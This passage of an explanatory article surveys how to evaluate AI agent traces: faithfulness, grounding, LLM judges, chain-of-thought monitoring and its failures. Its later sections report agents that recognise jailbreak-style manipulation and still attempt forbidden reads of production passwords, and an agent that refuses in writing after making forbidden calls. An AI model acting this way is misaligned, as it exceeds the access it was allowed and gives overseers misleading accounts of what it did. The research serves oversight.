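# Measuring how well an AI agent's reasoning, tool choices and failures can be explained

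## Agent traces and the questions asked of them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as a web search or a bank transfer, with specific arguments, such as the search terms or the account and amount. Software outside the model runs the function and returns the result, which researchers call an observation, and the model then decides what to do next. Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A trace is the full record of one run, including the task, the agent's instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, and the final answer. Each entry in the trace is a step.

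Traces are most of the evidence available for explaining why an agent acted as it did. Older methods of explaining AI systems scored how much each input feature, such as a word, contributed to a single prediction. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's run has no single prediction to explain. In their notation, each step $t$ consists of the agent's internal state $s_t$, its action $a_t$ and the resulting observation $o_t$. They call the whole run a trajectory, which is the sequence of these triples up to a final state $s_T$. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence, and a small early error may cause problems much later.

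Runs have also grown too long for people to read. Commercial agents now work for hours or even days, according to the organisers of *The First Workshop on Interpreting Agent Behavior*, a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS scheduled for 11 December 2026 in Australia. Their call for papers adds that benchmarks measure whether an agent succeeded but not what it did along the way.

### An invented example

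The following case is invented. An 80-euro order arrived six days late, and an agent must pay the customer the compensation owed.

1. The agent looks up the order.
2. It searches for the compensation policy and finds two versions, one from 2024 and one from 2026.
3. It writes that the newest policy applies, then opens the 2024 one, which grants 20% of the order's value when a delivery is more than five days late. The 2026 policy grants 10%.
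4. It computes the compensation as 16 euros.
5. A second agent, a reviewer with instructions to check the amount against current policy, approves it.
6. The first agent pays the 16 euros.
7. It reports that the task is complete.

The right amount was 8 euros.

The reasoning was flawed, even though each step was correct on its own. The newest policy did apply, and 20% of 80 is 16, but the 20% rate came from a policy that the agent had just ruled out.

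A trace can be checked for whether the agent's stated reasoning matched its action and whether that reasoning influenced the action. At step 3 the reasoning did not match the action, but whether it influenced the choice is harder to settle. Something the agent never wrote down may have led it to the 2024 document, or the agent may have followed its written reasoning and then copied the wrong document's identifier. The reason an agent states for a tool call is its rationale, and *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites earlier findings that rationales can be plausible justifications with no causal role in the outcome.

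Which step caused the failure? Step 3 introduced the wrong rate, step 5 failed to catch it and step 6 moved the money. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive step, roughly the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Finding a fault is only part of that search, because many faults in a trace are harmless. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 flag several kinds of fault in an agent's traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks. Runs flagged for incorrect tool calls succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for runs without that flag. With so few runs, the gap may be chance, or, as they suggest, the agents that drew this flag may have been attempting more complicated things.

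### What a trace holds, and what outsiders see of it

Logging formats differ from system to system. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) converts them all to the same six kinds of entry: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response. It separates tool inputs from tool outputs because the agent writes the inputs and the environment supplies the outputs, and only the outputs count as outside evidence. TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), provides a fuller record. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes the model's input and output text for every action, and the task instruction, agent configuration and system architecture for every run. The 175 runs that *ReCast* drew from it average 25 steps at which the failure might have begun, and the longest has 59.

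Few outsiders can see an agent's full trace, and the most obvious gap is the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and newer Claude models return empty reasoning text unless the customer requests a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries available on request and the raw reasoning tokens hidden. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's gpt-oss models produce raw reasoning that the operator can read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought.

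So a researcher who studies the "reasoning" of a Claude model through its public interface is reading text that another model wrote. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort what an observer may have into four tiers by distance from the computation: the model's internal activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They argue that each step away from the computation can remove hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test how much provider summaries lose.

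A trace may also lack the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, or the exact input to each step, though these gaps get less attention. Suppose the refund trace records only that the reviewer at step 5 approved 16 euros. A reader cannot then tell whether the reviewer had the 2026 policy and overlooked the difference, or received only the amount and the 2024 text. In the second case, the fault lies with whatever assembled the reviewer's input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, an LLM reading complete traces named the right agent in 62% of failed runs and the right step in 28%. When it read only the outputs of each step, those figures fell to 51% and 16%.

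### Four properties that come apart

People who call a trace "explainable" may mean any of four things. Reasoning quality is how valid, coherent, grounded and useful the written reasoning is, regardless of what caused the action. Grounding is whether a claim in the reasoning is supported by what the agent had been told or had observed by then. It is part of reasoning quality, but researchers often measure it separately. Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the action. Monitorability is how accurately an observer can predict a given property of the agent's behaviour from its reasoning or trace.

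A reader can judge quality and grounding from the trace alone if it is complete. Judging faithfulness takes an experiment or a look inside the model, because faithfulness concerns what caused the agent's behavior. Monitorability depends on the observer as much as on the trace, and also on the property being monitored. In the refund trace, it is easy to see which policy the agent opened, because the tool call at step 3 shows it, but hard to tell why the agent opened it.

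Reasoning can be grounded and still poor. The 20% rate at step 4 is supported by a document the agent had opened, but it was the wrong document. Vineis and colleagues check grounding by splitting a task into requirements and asking, at each step, whether the agent acts as though a requirement is settled and whether some entry in the trace supports that. It counts as a mismatch if the agent treats a requirement as settled without evidence in the trace, or as open when the evidence is already there. In the refund example, the verdict would depend on how the requirement is worded. The 2024 document satisfies "find the rate for late deliveries", but nothing in the trace satisfies "find the rate in the current policy". Vineis and colleagues state that their labels do not assess whether the final answer is correct.

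A trace can faithfully report bad reasoning. If the agent at step 3 had written that it would open the 2024 policy because it was the first search result, and that position really had decided the matter, the trace would be an accurate account of a poor decision. Sound reasoning can also be unfaithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can reach the right answer through a valid derivation that is not how the model got there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which information from the prompt may reach the answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. A well-written chain of thought is compatible with either.

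A model can reach a correct diagnosis under an influence that its written reasoning doesn't mention. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models hard diagnostic cases and compared how often they reached the right diagnosis with and without a given detail about the patient. They concentrated on diagnoses that the models almost never reached without a chain of thought, so the text could not simply be justifying an answer the model already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses with these diagnoses, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned it. Grading the answers for correctness would not reveal this influence, and reading the reasoning would usually give the wrong idea of whether sex had mattered. The comparison gives only a minimum share across many responses, so it cannot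 be used to identify which ones were influenced.

Li and colleagues describe a case where monitoring works but the faithfulness of the reasoning remains unknown. They gave DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, multiple-choice questions with a note that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly separated 22 of the resulting answers into the 11 that had changed and the 11 that had not. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success does not show that the reasoning helped. About 73% of the traces they examined mentioned the expert, but a mention does not necessarily describe how the note affected the model. Seven attempts to find a compact place inside the model where the note had its effect all failed.

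Li and colleagues' other study points the opposite way, but its evidence is weaker. The same model examined code for security holes, and the researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The difference was just short of conventional statistical significance. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step was connected to the answer, but it is far from proof that the reasoning was faithful. Monitoring worked poorly in this study. A panel of three LLMs saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer, and gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time.

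### Why a language model does most of the grading

That panel is an example of an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or diagnose another model's output. The judge typically receives the trace and a list of criteria and returns a label for each criterion, sometimes with a justification. Most measures of reasoning and failure in agents use an LLM judge at some stage because the alternatives are limited. An automatic check of the shop's database would show that 16 euros left the account instead of 8, but not where the run went wrong, a limitation of such checks that *Catching One in Five* (2026) also notes. People can read traces, but this is slow and expensive. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a run can have hundreds of steps, and the grader must decide for each one which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible and whether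 the step makes progress on it.

A judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to decide. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge differed from human judgments on fewer than 4% of 941 decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree). In the security study, the panel's kappa against human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29, while two humans grading the same material reached 0.56. The panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It passed one that wrongly claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program underestimate the string's length and overflow its memory when copying. The copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the length, so nothing overflows. The models and tasks in the two studies differ too much to attribute the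 contrast to any one factor, but *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) offers a hint from a single set of coding runs. Its LLM judges agreed strongly with human annotators on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log.

Even a consistent judge needs this kind of comparison. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict on a repeat grading 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still measure something different from the benchmark, though these figures don't show which of the two was wrong.

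The reviewer at step 5 of the refund is also an LLM judge, one that works inside the run. It overlooked a wrong value in a tool call (16 instead of 8), an error that *BabelJudge* (2026) calls "argument blindness".

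## Scoring how good the written reasoning is

A correct answer is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model may have recalled it from training or picked the option most closely associated with the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can answer immediately if it has seen the phrase "appeal to ignorance" but cannot work out the name otherwise, so the question hardly tests reasoning. The paper argues that researchers should evaluate the intermediate steps instead of relying on the answer alone.

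To score written reasoning, a researcher typically splits it into steps, grades the steps against chosen criteria and combines the grades into a score. Some methods instead grade the whole text at once.

### Steps and criteria

The simplest way to split a chain of thought is to start a new step at every sentence or blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, warn that the size of a step then depends on the format of the text the model was trained on. A model could improve its average score just by writing shorter sentences, since one false claim is a fifth of an argument written in five sentences but a twentieth of the same argument written in twenty. An agent's reasoning can also be split at its tool calls, though the reasoning before a single call may still contain a dozen claims.

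Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the criteria in use and grouped them into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step is factual if it is true according to the question and any documents supplied with it. Their February 2025 draft called this "groundedness", which they changed to "factuality" in the version published that November. A step is valid if it contains no errors of inference. For questions about facts, this usually means that the step follows from earlier ones or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics, it means that the calculation is right.

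The same false sentence can fail on factuality or validity, depending on what came before it. Suppose a model writes that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question gave the year as 1955, the step fails on factuality. If earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, it fails on validity, because those steps imply 1955.

A step is coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has introduced the 42. Deleting a line from a correct proof can make the next line incoherent, even though that line still follows from the premises. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two groups of annotators who disagreed about whether an explanation needed to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

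Utility is whether the step helps to reach the correct answer. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because it belongs to a solution: 12 − 6 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. Where no solution is available for comparison, researchers can estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step. Another method measures how much a piece of reasoning $t$ helps a model predict the answer $a$ to a question $q$:

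$$\mathrm{CVI}(t \to a \mid q) = -\log g'(a \mid q) + \log g(a \mid q, t)$$

Here $g'$ is a model trained to predict the answer from the question alone, and $g$ is one trained to predict it from the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.5, the value is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. All these measures of utility require the right answer or a correct solution, but a grader can often judge the other three criteria without either.

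### From trained scorers to LLM judges

Golovneva and colleagues published ROSCOE, a suite of metrics, in 2023, at a time when researchers graded reasoning with small models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These models handled factuality well. On REVEAL, a benchmark for testing graders of commonsense reasoning, one of them checked claims against the source accurately but, according to Lee and Hockenmaier, trailed prompted LLMs by more than 10 points at judging validity.

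The other main approach was to use process reward models, which are language models with an added output layer, trained to score each step. Some were trained on validity, using human labels of whether steps were correct, and others on utility, using estimates of how often a step led to the right answer. Among those built on the same base model, the models trained on utility were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity.

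Prompted LLM judges now do much of this grading. They can apply a new criterion from a written description, without training data for it, whereas good process reward models exist mainly for mathematics. Generative verifiers combine the two approaches by writing a critique and then using it to produce a score.

### The Filtered Reasoning Score

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, give an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the model's reasoning and answer, the correct answer, and a rubric. The judge returns a whole number from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" here means that the reasoning is internally consistent and makes no unjustified leaps. That is close to validity, and it is not faithfulness in the sense defined earlier. With $s_d(r)$ as the judge's grade for criterion $d$ on trace $r$, the score is:

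$$\mathrm{ReasoningScore}(r) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d}\frac{s_d(r)-1}{4}$$

A trace with four 5s scores 1 and a trace with four 1s scores 0.

To filter the traces, Pathak and colleagues sample 16 for each problem and measure the model's confidence in each one as the average probability it gave to its least probable 10% of tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). They pool the traces for a given model and benchmark, keep the most confident 10%, and average the reasoning scores of a sample of those. They argue that this is more relevant than an average over everything the model might have written, because deployed systems often act on the output the model is most confident in.

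The tests covered nine open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of mathematics, science and common sense. None of the tasks involved tools. On one mathematics benchmark, two models each answered 63.6% of the problems correctly but differed by 16.5 points out of 100 on the filtered score. Across all six benchmarks, the model with the highest average accuracy ranked seventh on the average filtered score.

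Three of the four criteria measured nearly the same thing. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another (Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering). Factuality's correlation with each of them was only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria, with a correlation of 0.994. The formula weights the criteria equally, so in practice about three quarters of the score reflects how orderly and sound the argument looks, and the rest reflects whether its claims match the problem.

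Pathak and colleagues suggest that the criteria overlap because most of their benchmarks are arithmetic, where one error usually damages the argument in several ways. The rubric probably contributes too, because it tells the judge to deduct faithfulness points for "logical leaps without justification" and coherence points for "missing connecting logic", which are hard to tell apart. The judge also gives all four grades in one response, so a poor impression on one criterion may affect the others. Still, the split between factuality and the other criteria is unlikely to come from this rubric alone. Lee and Hockenmaier found a similar pattern in published results from other graders, where skill at judging validity correlated strongly with skill at judging coherence but only weakly with skill at judging factuality.

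These correlations are between averages, but a single trace's scores can vary widely across the criteria. One model had to find how many pages a day someone reads if each 249-page book takes 3 days. It correctly computed 83, then repeated variations of "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. The judge gave it 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness and 1 for each of the others, for an overall score of 0.31. Another model had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first took the factor to be 4, then recalculated it as 12, checked twice more and correctly answered 23. It received 2 on every criterion, or 0.25 overall.

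So the model that found and fixed its own mistake scored below the one that got stuck in a loop. Whether that is fair depends on what the score is for. The second trace is bad exposition, and the judge was right to penalise its early error and repeated calculations. But it reached the right answer because the model checked its work. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing metrics do not suit models that hesitate and backtrack, since a wrong step followed by a correction lowers both validity and utility. Many current models, including those behind agents, reason this way.

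How a researcher combines the grades also matters. The researcher can average a process reward model's scores, or take the lowest or the last one. Pathak and colleagues ranked models with the process reward model Math-Shepherd and found almost no relation to their own ranking (0.15) when it graded unfiltered traces. The relation was strong (0.78) when they kept only the confident traces and used the last step's score. They attribute part of the difference to repetitive text, in which each repeated step is valid on its own. But the choice of traces seems to matter more. Phi-4-Reasoning, the model that got stuck in a loop, came first on unfiltered traces whether the process reward model or the LLM judge graded them.

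### Agreement with people, and bias

To check the judge, Pathak and colleagues had ten people grade 500 traces with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's grades. The judge was within one point of the human grade 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Being within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because two graders choosing numbers at random would meet it 52% of the time. The judge was within one point of another LLM, GPT-4o, on 82% of grades but matched it exactly on only 50%. Only one person graded each trace, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed.

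Both the judge and the human graders could see the correct answer. If this made the judge more lenient toward reasoning that reached it, the humans may have been more lenient too, and agreement between them would not reveal the bias. This matters because flawed reasoning often reaches the correct answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the share of traces with a correct answer but invalid reasoning reached 51.8%, according to an earlier benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier cite. A researcher can reduce this bias by withholding the final answer and showing the judge only what came before the step it is grading. However, the judge then can't directly assess utility, which depends on the answer.

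The length and style of a trace can also influence its grade. Pathak and colleagues tested whether their filtered score predicted how much better a model's most confident trace would be than a random one. The correlation was 0.49, but it fell to 0.31 after they controlled for length, variety of vocabulary and repetition. It was 0.37 when a different LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the traces being compared. The score therefore contains some information beyond style, but using the same judge for the prediction and the outcome inflated the correlation. These tests do not show how much a grade would change if the same argument were written at greater length.

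Fluent writing is probably a more serious problem for anyone reading traces. In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn that models evaluating reasoning may confidently call it coherent even when one step does not imply the next. They make controlled changes to the reasoning to separate real dependence between steps from the evaluator's bias. The judges in Li and colleagues' security study performed poorly, which is consistent with this warning, although nobody tested whether fluency was the cause.

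### Checking an agent's thoughts against its evidence

Agents make one part of the grading easier, because tools return information that a judge can compare with the reasoning. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, use this in a method called TRACE. They divide a run into steps $s_t = (th_t, a_t, i_t, o_t)$, made up of the agent's thought, the tool it chose, the input to that tool and the observation that came back. After each step, they add the tool, input and observation to an evidence bank:

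$$\mathcal{E}_t = \{(a_1,i_1,o_1), \ldots, (a_t,i_t,o_t)\}$$

The thoughts stay out of the bank, so an agent can't support a claim by pointing to something it wrote earlier.

An LLM judge decides whether the user's request and the evidence gathered before each step support the agent's thought at that step. If they don't, the step counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of such steps in the run. The judge's instructions allow plans and reasonable inferences. In a task about beer, for example, an agent that sees a bottle may assume it contains beer.

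Efficiency comes after the run. The judge receives the final answer and the whole evidence bank and picks out the smallest set of evidence $\mathcal{E}_{min}$ needed to reach that answer:

$$\mathrm{Eff} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}$$

If an agent made five tool calls and needed four, its efficiency is 0.8. The main results include only runs with a correct answer. The judge's instructions are less strict than the formula, since under them evidence is inefficient only if it is completely irrelevant. Read literally, they would not count a second identical search as inefficient. The judge must also evaluate the path "without using hindsight", although its input includes the final answer.

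Adaptivity measures how an agent responds when a tool fails. Kim and colleagues added fake tools such as "FastCalculator" alongside the working "Calculator". An agent that called a fake tool received a message that the tool was unavailable. The agent scored 1 for that failure if its next thought acknowledged the problem and its next action was a sensible alternative, and 0 otherwise.

TRACE does not compare a run with a single reference solution, because that would penalise agents that make the same calls in another valid order. To test it, Kim and colleagues took correct runs from GTA, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, had GPT-4o insert flaws, and measured how accurately different judges labelled the steps. They compared TRACE with a plain LLM judge that read the whole run without an evidence bank.

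| Judge model | Efficiency, plain judge | Efficiency, TRACE | Hallucination, plain judge | Hallucination, TRACE | Adaptivity, plain judge | Adaptivity, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
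| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 79.0% | 85.3% |

TRACE helped most with efficiency, but on a second dataset, where efficiency was the only measure, the gain was only −0.3 to +1.8 points for the four stronger judges and 19 for the weakest. The hallucination figures look high partly because most steps were fine. GPT-4o was told to insert one hallucination into a run, so a judge that approved every thought would still be right about all the others. The inserted errors could also be blatant. In the example given to GPT-4o, a tool reads the brand on a bottle as Magna and the agent then calls it Heineken. Three LLMs checked the flawed runs, and a person who inspected a sample agreed with them 98.79% of the time, so the labels are probably sound, but the test shows only that judges can find planted errors.

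On real runs, the judges disagreed much more. Kim and colleagues had agents attempt the GTA tasks and used four of these models to grade them. For the agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 68% of the steps free of hallucination, o3-mini 81%, GPT-4.1 84% and Llama-3.3-70B 95%. In the test with planted errors, all four had graded 95% to 96% of steps correctly. A good result on planted errors therefore did not guarantee agreement on natural ones, though these judges date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may agree more closely.

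An agent can also get an excellent hallucination score by doing very little. The agent built on Mistral-7B passed the hallucination check on 99.9% of its steps because it stopped as soon as it decided that it could not continue, but its accuracy was 1.5%. The scores are more informative when agents are about equally accurate. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were both about 53% accurate, but GPT-4.1 recovered from 81% of tool failures and o3-mini from 63%.

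### When a true statement counts as a hallucination

TRACE counts a specific fact as a hallucination if the evidence bank does not contain it, even when the fact is true and the model knows it from training. Kim and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted to test whether an agent can select and use the right tool, and an agent that remembers an exchange rate instead of looking it up has skipped that step.

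This rule makes sense for many agents. A customer-service agent should not apply a refund policy from memory, since the policy may have changed and nobody could check where the agent got it. The rule makes less sense for stable common knowledge. An agent that writes that Paris is the capital of France without looking it up has done nothing wrong, but a strict judge would give it the same label as an agent that invented an invoice number, so models that know more could look worse. The word "hallucination" also suggests falsehood, so a reader who sees a rate of 10% may wrongly conclude that a tenth of the agent's thoughts were false. Reporting unsupported claims and contradicted claims separately would be clearer.

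The opposite error is also possible, because the evidence bank stores whatever a tool returns. An agent that repeats a false statement from a web page is scored as fully grounded.

### Grading the refund

In the refund example, the mistake at step 3 is a mismatch between the text and the action. A judge that graded only the sentence about the newest policy would pass it on all four criteria, since it was true and relevant. TRACE compares each thought with earlier evidence, but unless a tool has failed, it doesn't compare the thought with the action that follows. It might even flag the true sentence, since the search results listed two policies without stating that the newer one applied. A judge could call the sentence a reasonable inference or unsupported background knowledge.

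Step 4 passes more easily. Both of its numbers come from earlier observations, so it is grounded and coherent. Its validity depends on what the judge grades. The calculation is valid, but the claim that the customer is owed 16 euros is not, because it conflicts with what the agent wrote at step 3 about the newest policy. Utility is the criterion most likely to expose the problem, but only if the judge knows that the right amount was 8 euros. Even then, the judge might attribute the error to the calculation instead of the choice of document.

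TRACE would therefore report at most one hallucination in the agent's first four steps, and quite possibly none. It would give no adaptivity score because no tool failed, and no main efficiency score because that measure excludes runs with a wrong answer. The reviewer at step 5 would be harder to grade. For systems with several agents, Kim and colleagues keep a separate evidence bank for each agent, which would show whether the reviewer had looked up the 2026 policy before approving the payment.

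A higher score can justify preferring one model to another if the same judge graded both on the same kind of task and the gap is larger than the disagreement between judges. It is much weaker support for approving a particular action. An unsupported claim in the refund trace would be a good reason to stop and read the trace, but finding no unsupported claims would not show that 16 euros was correct or that the written reasoning led the agent to the document it opened. A simple rule comparing the opened policy's date with the dates in the search results would have caught this error without grading any reasoning.

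## Testing whether the action follows from the reasoning

An agent often states a conclusion before it acts, such as "I should fold" or "I'll open the 2026 policy". Even if the agent reasons well, its conclusion may not follow from the reasoning, or its action may not match the conclusion. A researcher can check for both problems by comparing parts of the trace. To find out whether the text influenced the action at all, the researcher has to change the text and see whether the agent acts differently.

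### A poker table with a rule for every decision

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked the two links separately in a simulator for Texas Hold'em poker, with a language model in every seat. Poker is convenient because a simple rule can give an action for every turn from two numbers. One is equity, which is roughly the agent's chance of winning the hand. The other is the pot odds, which compare the cost of staying in with the size of the pot:

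$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Ignoring later bets, calling pays off on average if the agent wins more than 16.7% of the time. Wang's rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise. The simulator estimates the true equity by playing out the hand 500 times with random cards.

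To test whether agents' actions matched their conclusions, Wang told them to write their decision on a separate, labelled line and then give the action in a format the simulator could execute. One program compared the labelled decision with the action. Another inferred the conclusion from the last phrase in the reasoning such as "should raise" or "best to call".

| Model | Mismatch, phrases in the text | Responses with a usable phrase | Mismatch, labelled decision | Responses with a labelled decision |
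|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not meaningful | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

When the decision is labelled, Haiku and Flash-Lite's actions almost always match their reasoning. If the decision is instead inferred from phrases in the reasoning, the two models appear to contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, because an agent weighing its options mentions several of them, and the last one it mentions is often not the one it chooses.

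The low figures are not very surprising, though, because the decision and the action appear next to each other in the same response, so the agent only has to repeat a word. There is more room for error when an agent concludes "open the newest policy" and then has to turn that into a document identifier.

### When the decision contradicts the rule

To test whether conclusions follow from reasoning, Wang had Haiku play 150 hands while writing four labelled lines before each action. In one hand, it wrote:

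- Equity: 0.42
- Pot odds: 0.167
- Rule: the rule above, restated in full
- Decision: call

The threshold for raising was 0.167 + 0.05, or 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku's explanation was that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Haiku departed from the simulator's recommended action in 731 of 1,928 fully labelled decisions, and Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 38% of the 653, Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15. In another 33%, or 218 decisions, the inputs were plausible but Haiku broke the rule it had just restated. The rest were close decisions. Of the 218, 99.5% were cautious errors, in which Haiku should have raised under the rule but instead called, folded or checked (passed without betting). Its stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

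Wang argues that an agent that couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions, so the one-sided errors suggest hedging. But part of this asymmetry may be built in, because raising is the boldest option and any departure from a raise counts as cautious. Wang does not report how often the rule called for something else. The rule is also crude, because when the agent can check, the pot odds are 0 and the rule is to raise with any equity above 0.05, which is often bad poker.

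The rule wasn't Haiku's own either, since the prompt dictated its wording. Haiku may have copied out the rule without accepting it, then called because the hand looked weak. In that case, its remark about marginal strength could accurately explain the decision, even though the four labelled lines contradict one another.

A change to the prompt gives better evidence that Haiku could follow the rule. Wang told some agents to apply it mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the recommended action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. About 96% of the remaining misapplications were still cautious. In a separate test, giving Haiku a simpler version of the rule without asking for labelled lines raised agreement only slightly, from 53.1% under a minimal prompt to 54.6%.

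DeepSeek-Reasoner made this kind of mistake much less often. Misapplications were 8% of its 466 classifiable errors, while 52% came from poor equity estimates and 40% were close calls. However, Wang had to exclude the 38% of its responses that lacked the labelled lines. Those lines were also a short summary that the model wrote after its main reasoning, which was in a separate field. The test therefore shows that the summary was usually consistent with the decision, but not that the main reasoning was.

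This single-author study covers one game, and Wang ran the four-line test on only two models. Wang acknowledges that asking for labelled lines may change how an agent decides. The warning about inferring conclusions from loose phrases probably applies to other agents, though the percentages probably don't.

Few tasks come with a numerical rule, so someone usually has to judge whether a conclusion follows. *Verify Before You Commit* has an auditor look for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions, and record the step where each occurs. It calls a step "unfaithful" if the available information does not support it, which here counts as a failure of validity or grounding.

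### Naming a risk and acting anyway

An agent may also recognise a danger in its reasoning and then go ahead. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, call this a risk-acknowledged departure. They gave six models simulated tools for work such as handling patient records or server passwords, then asked for things that the rules forbade, often using known tricks for getting around a model's safety training. With $F(x)$ as the set of forbidden tool calls that the agent attempted in run $x$, the measure is:

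$$\mathrm{RAD}(x) = \mathrm{risk\_ack}(x) \land (F(x) \neq \varnothing)$$

A run counts if the agent acknowledges a risk in its reasoning and attempts at least one forbidden call. Fixed rules identify the forbidden calls fairly reliably. The check for acknowledged risk, $\mathrm{risk\_ack}$, is less reliable because it depends on ten text patterns.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the prompt was trying to manipulate it and that it should follow proper security practices. It then decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle" permission, and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The ten patterns would have missed this run because none of them matches its wording. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore call the measure exploratory and expect it to undercount. They report no separate rate for it, and it applies only to the two models whose reasoning they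 could read. Given how Anthropic's public interface works, the Claude text may also have been a summary rather than the original reasoning.

A broader keyword classifier placed 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs in a category for acknowledging a risk and proceeding. Nobody measured the classifier's error rate. Across all six models, it placed 629 of 636 unsafe runs on legal tasks in that category, perhaps because words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" are ordinary legal vocabulary as well as signs of caution.

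In the password run, the agent concluded that it would use the tools, and it did. But its decision to proceed did not follow from its recognition of the manipulation, much as Haiku's decision did not follow from the rule.

Another of their results looks more like a failure to act on a conclusion. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in writing. But they scored the refusal in the final message, after the calls had finished, so the agent may have decided to refuse only after seeing the data.

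### Editing the reasoning to see whether the action changes

Even a perfect match between reasoning and action does not show that the agent used its reasoning, because something else may have produced both. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, addressed this by editing the text in four ways:

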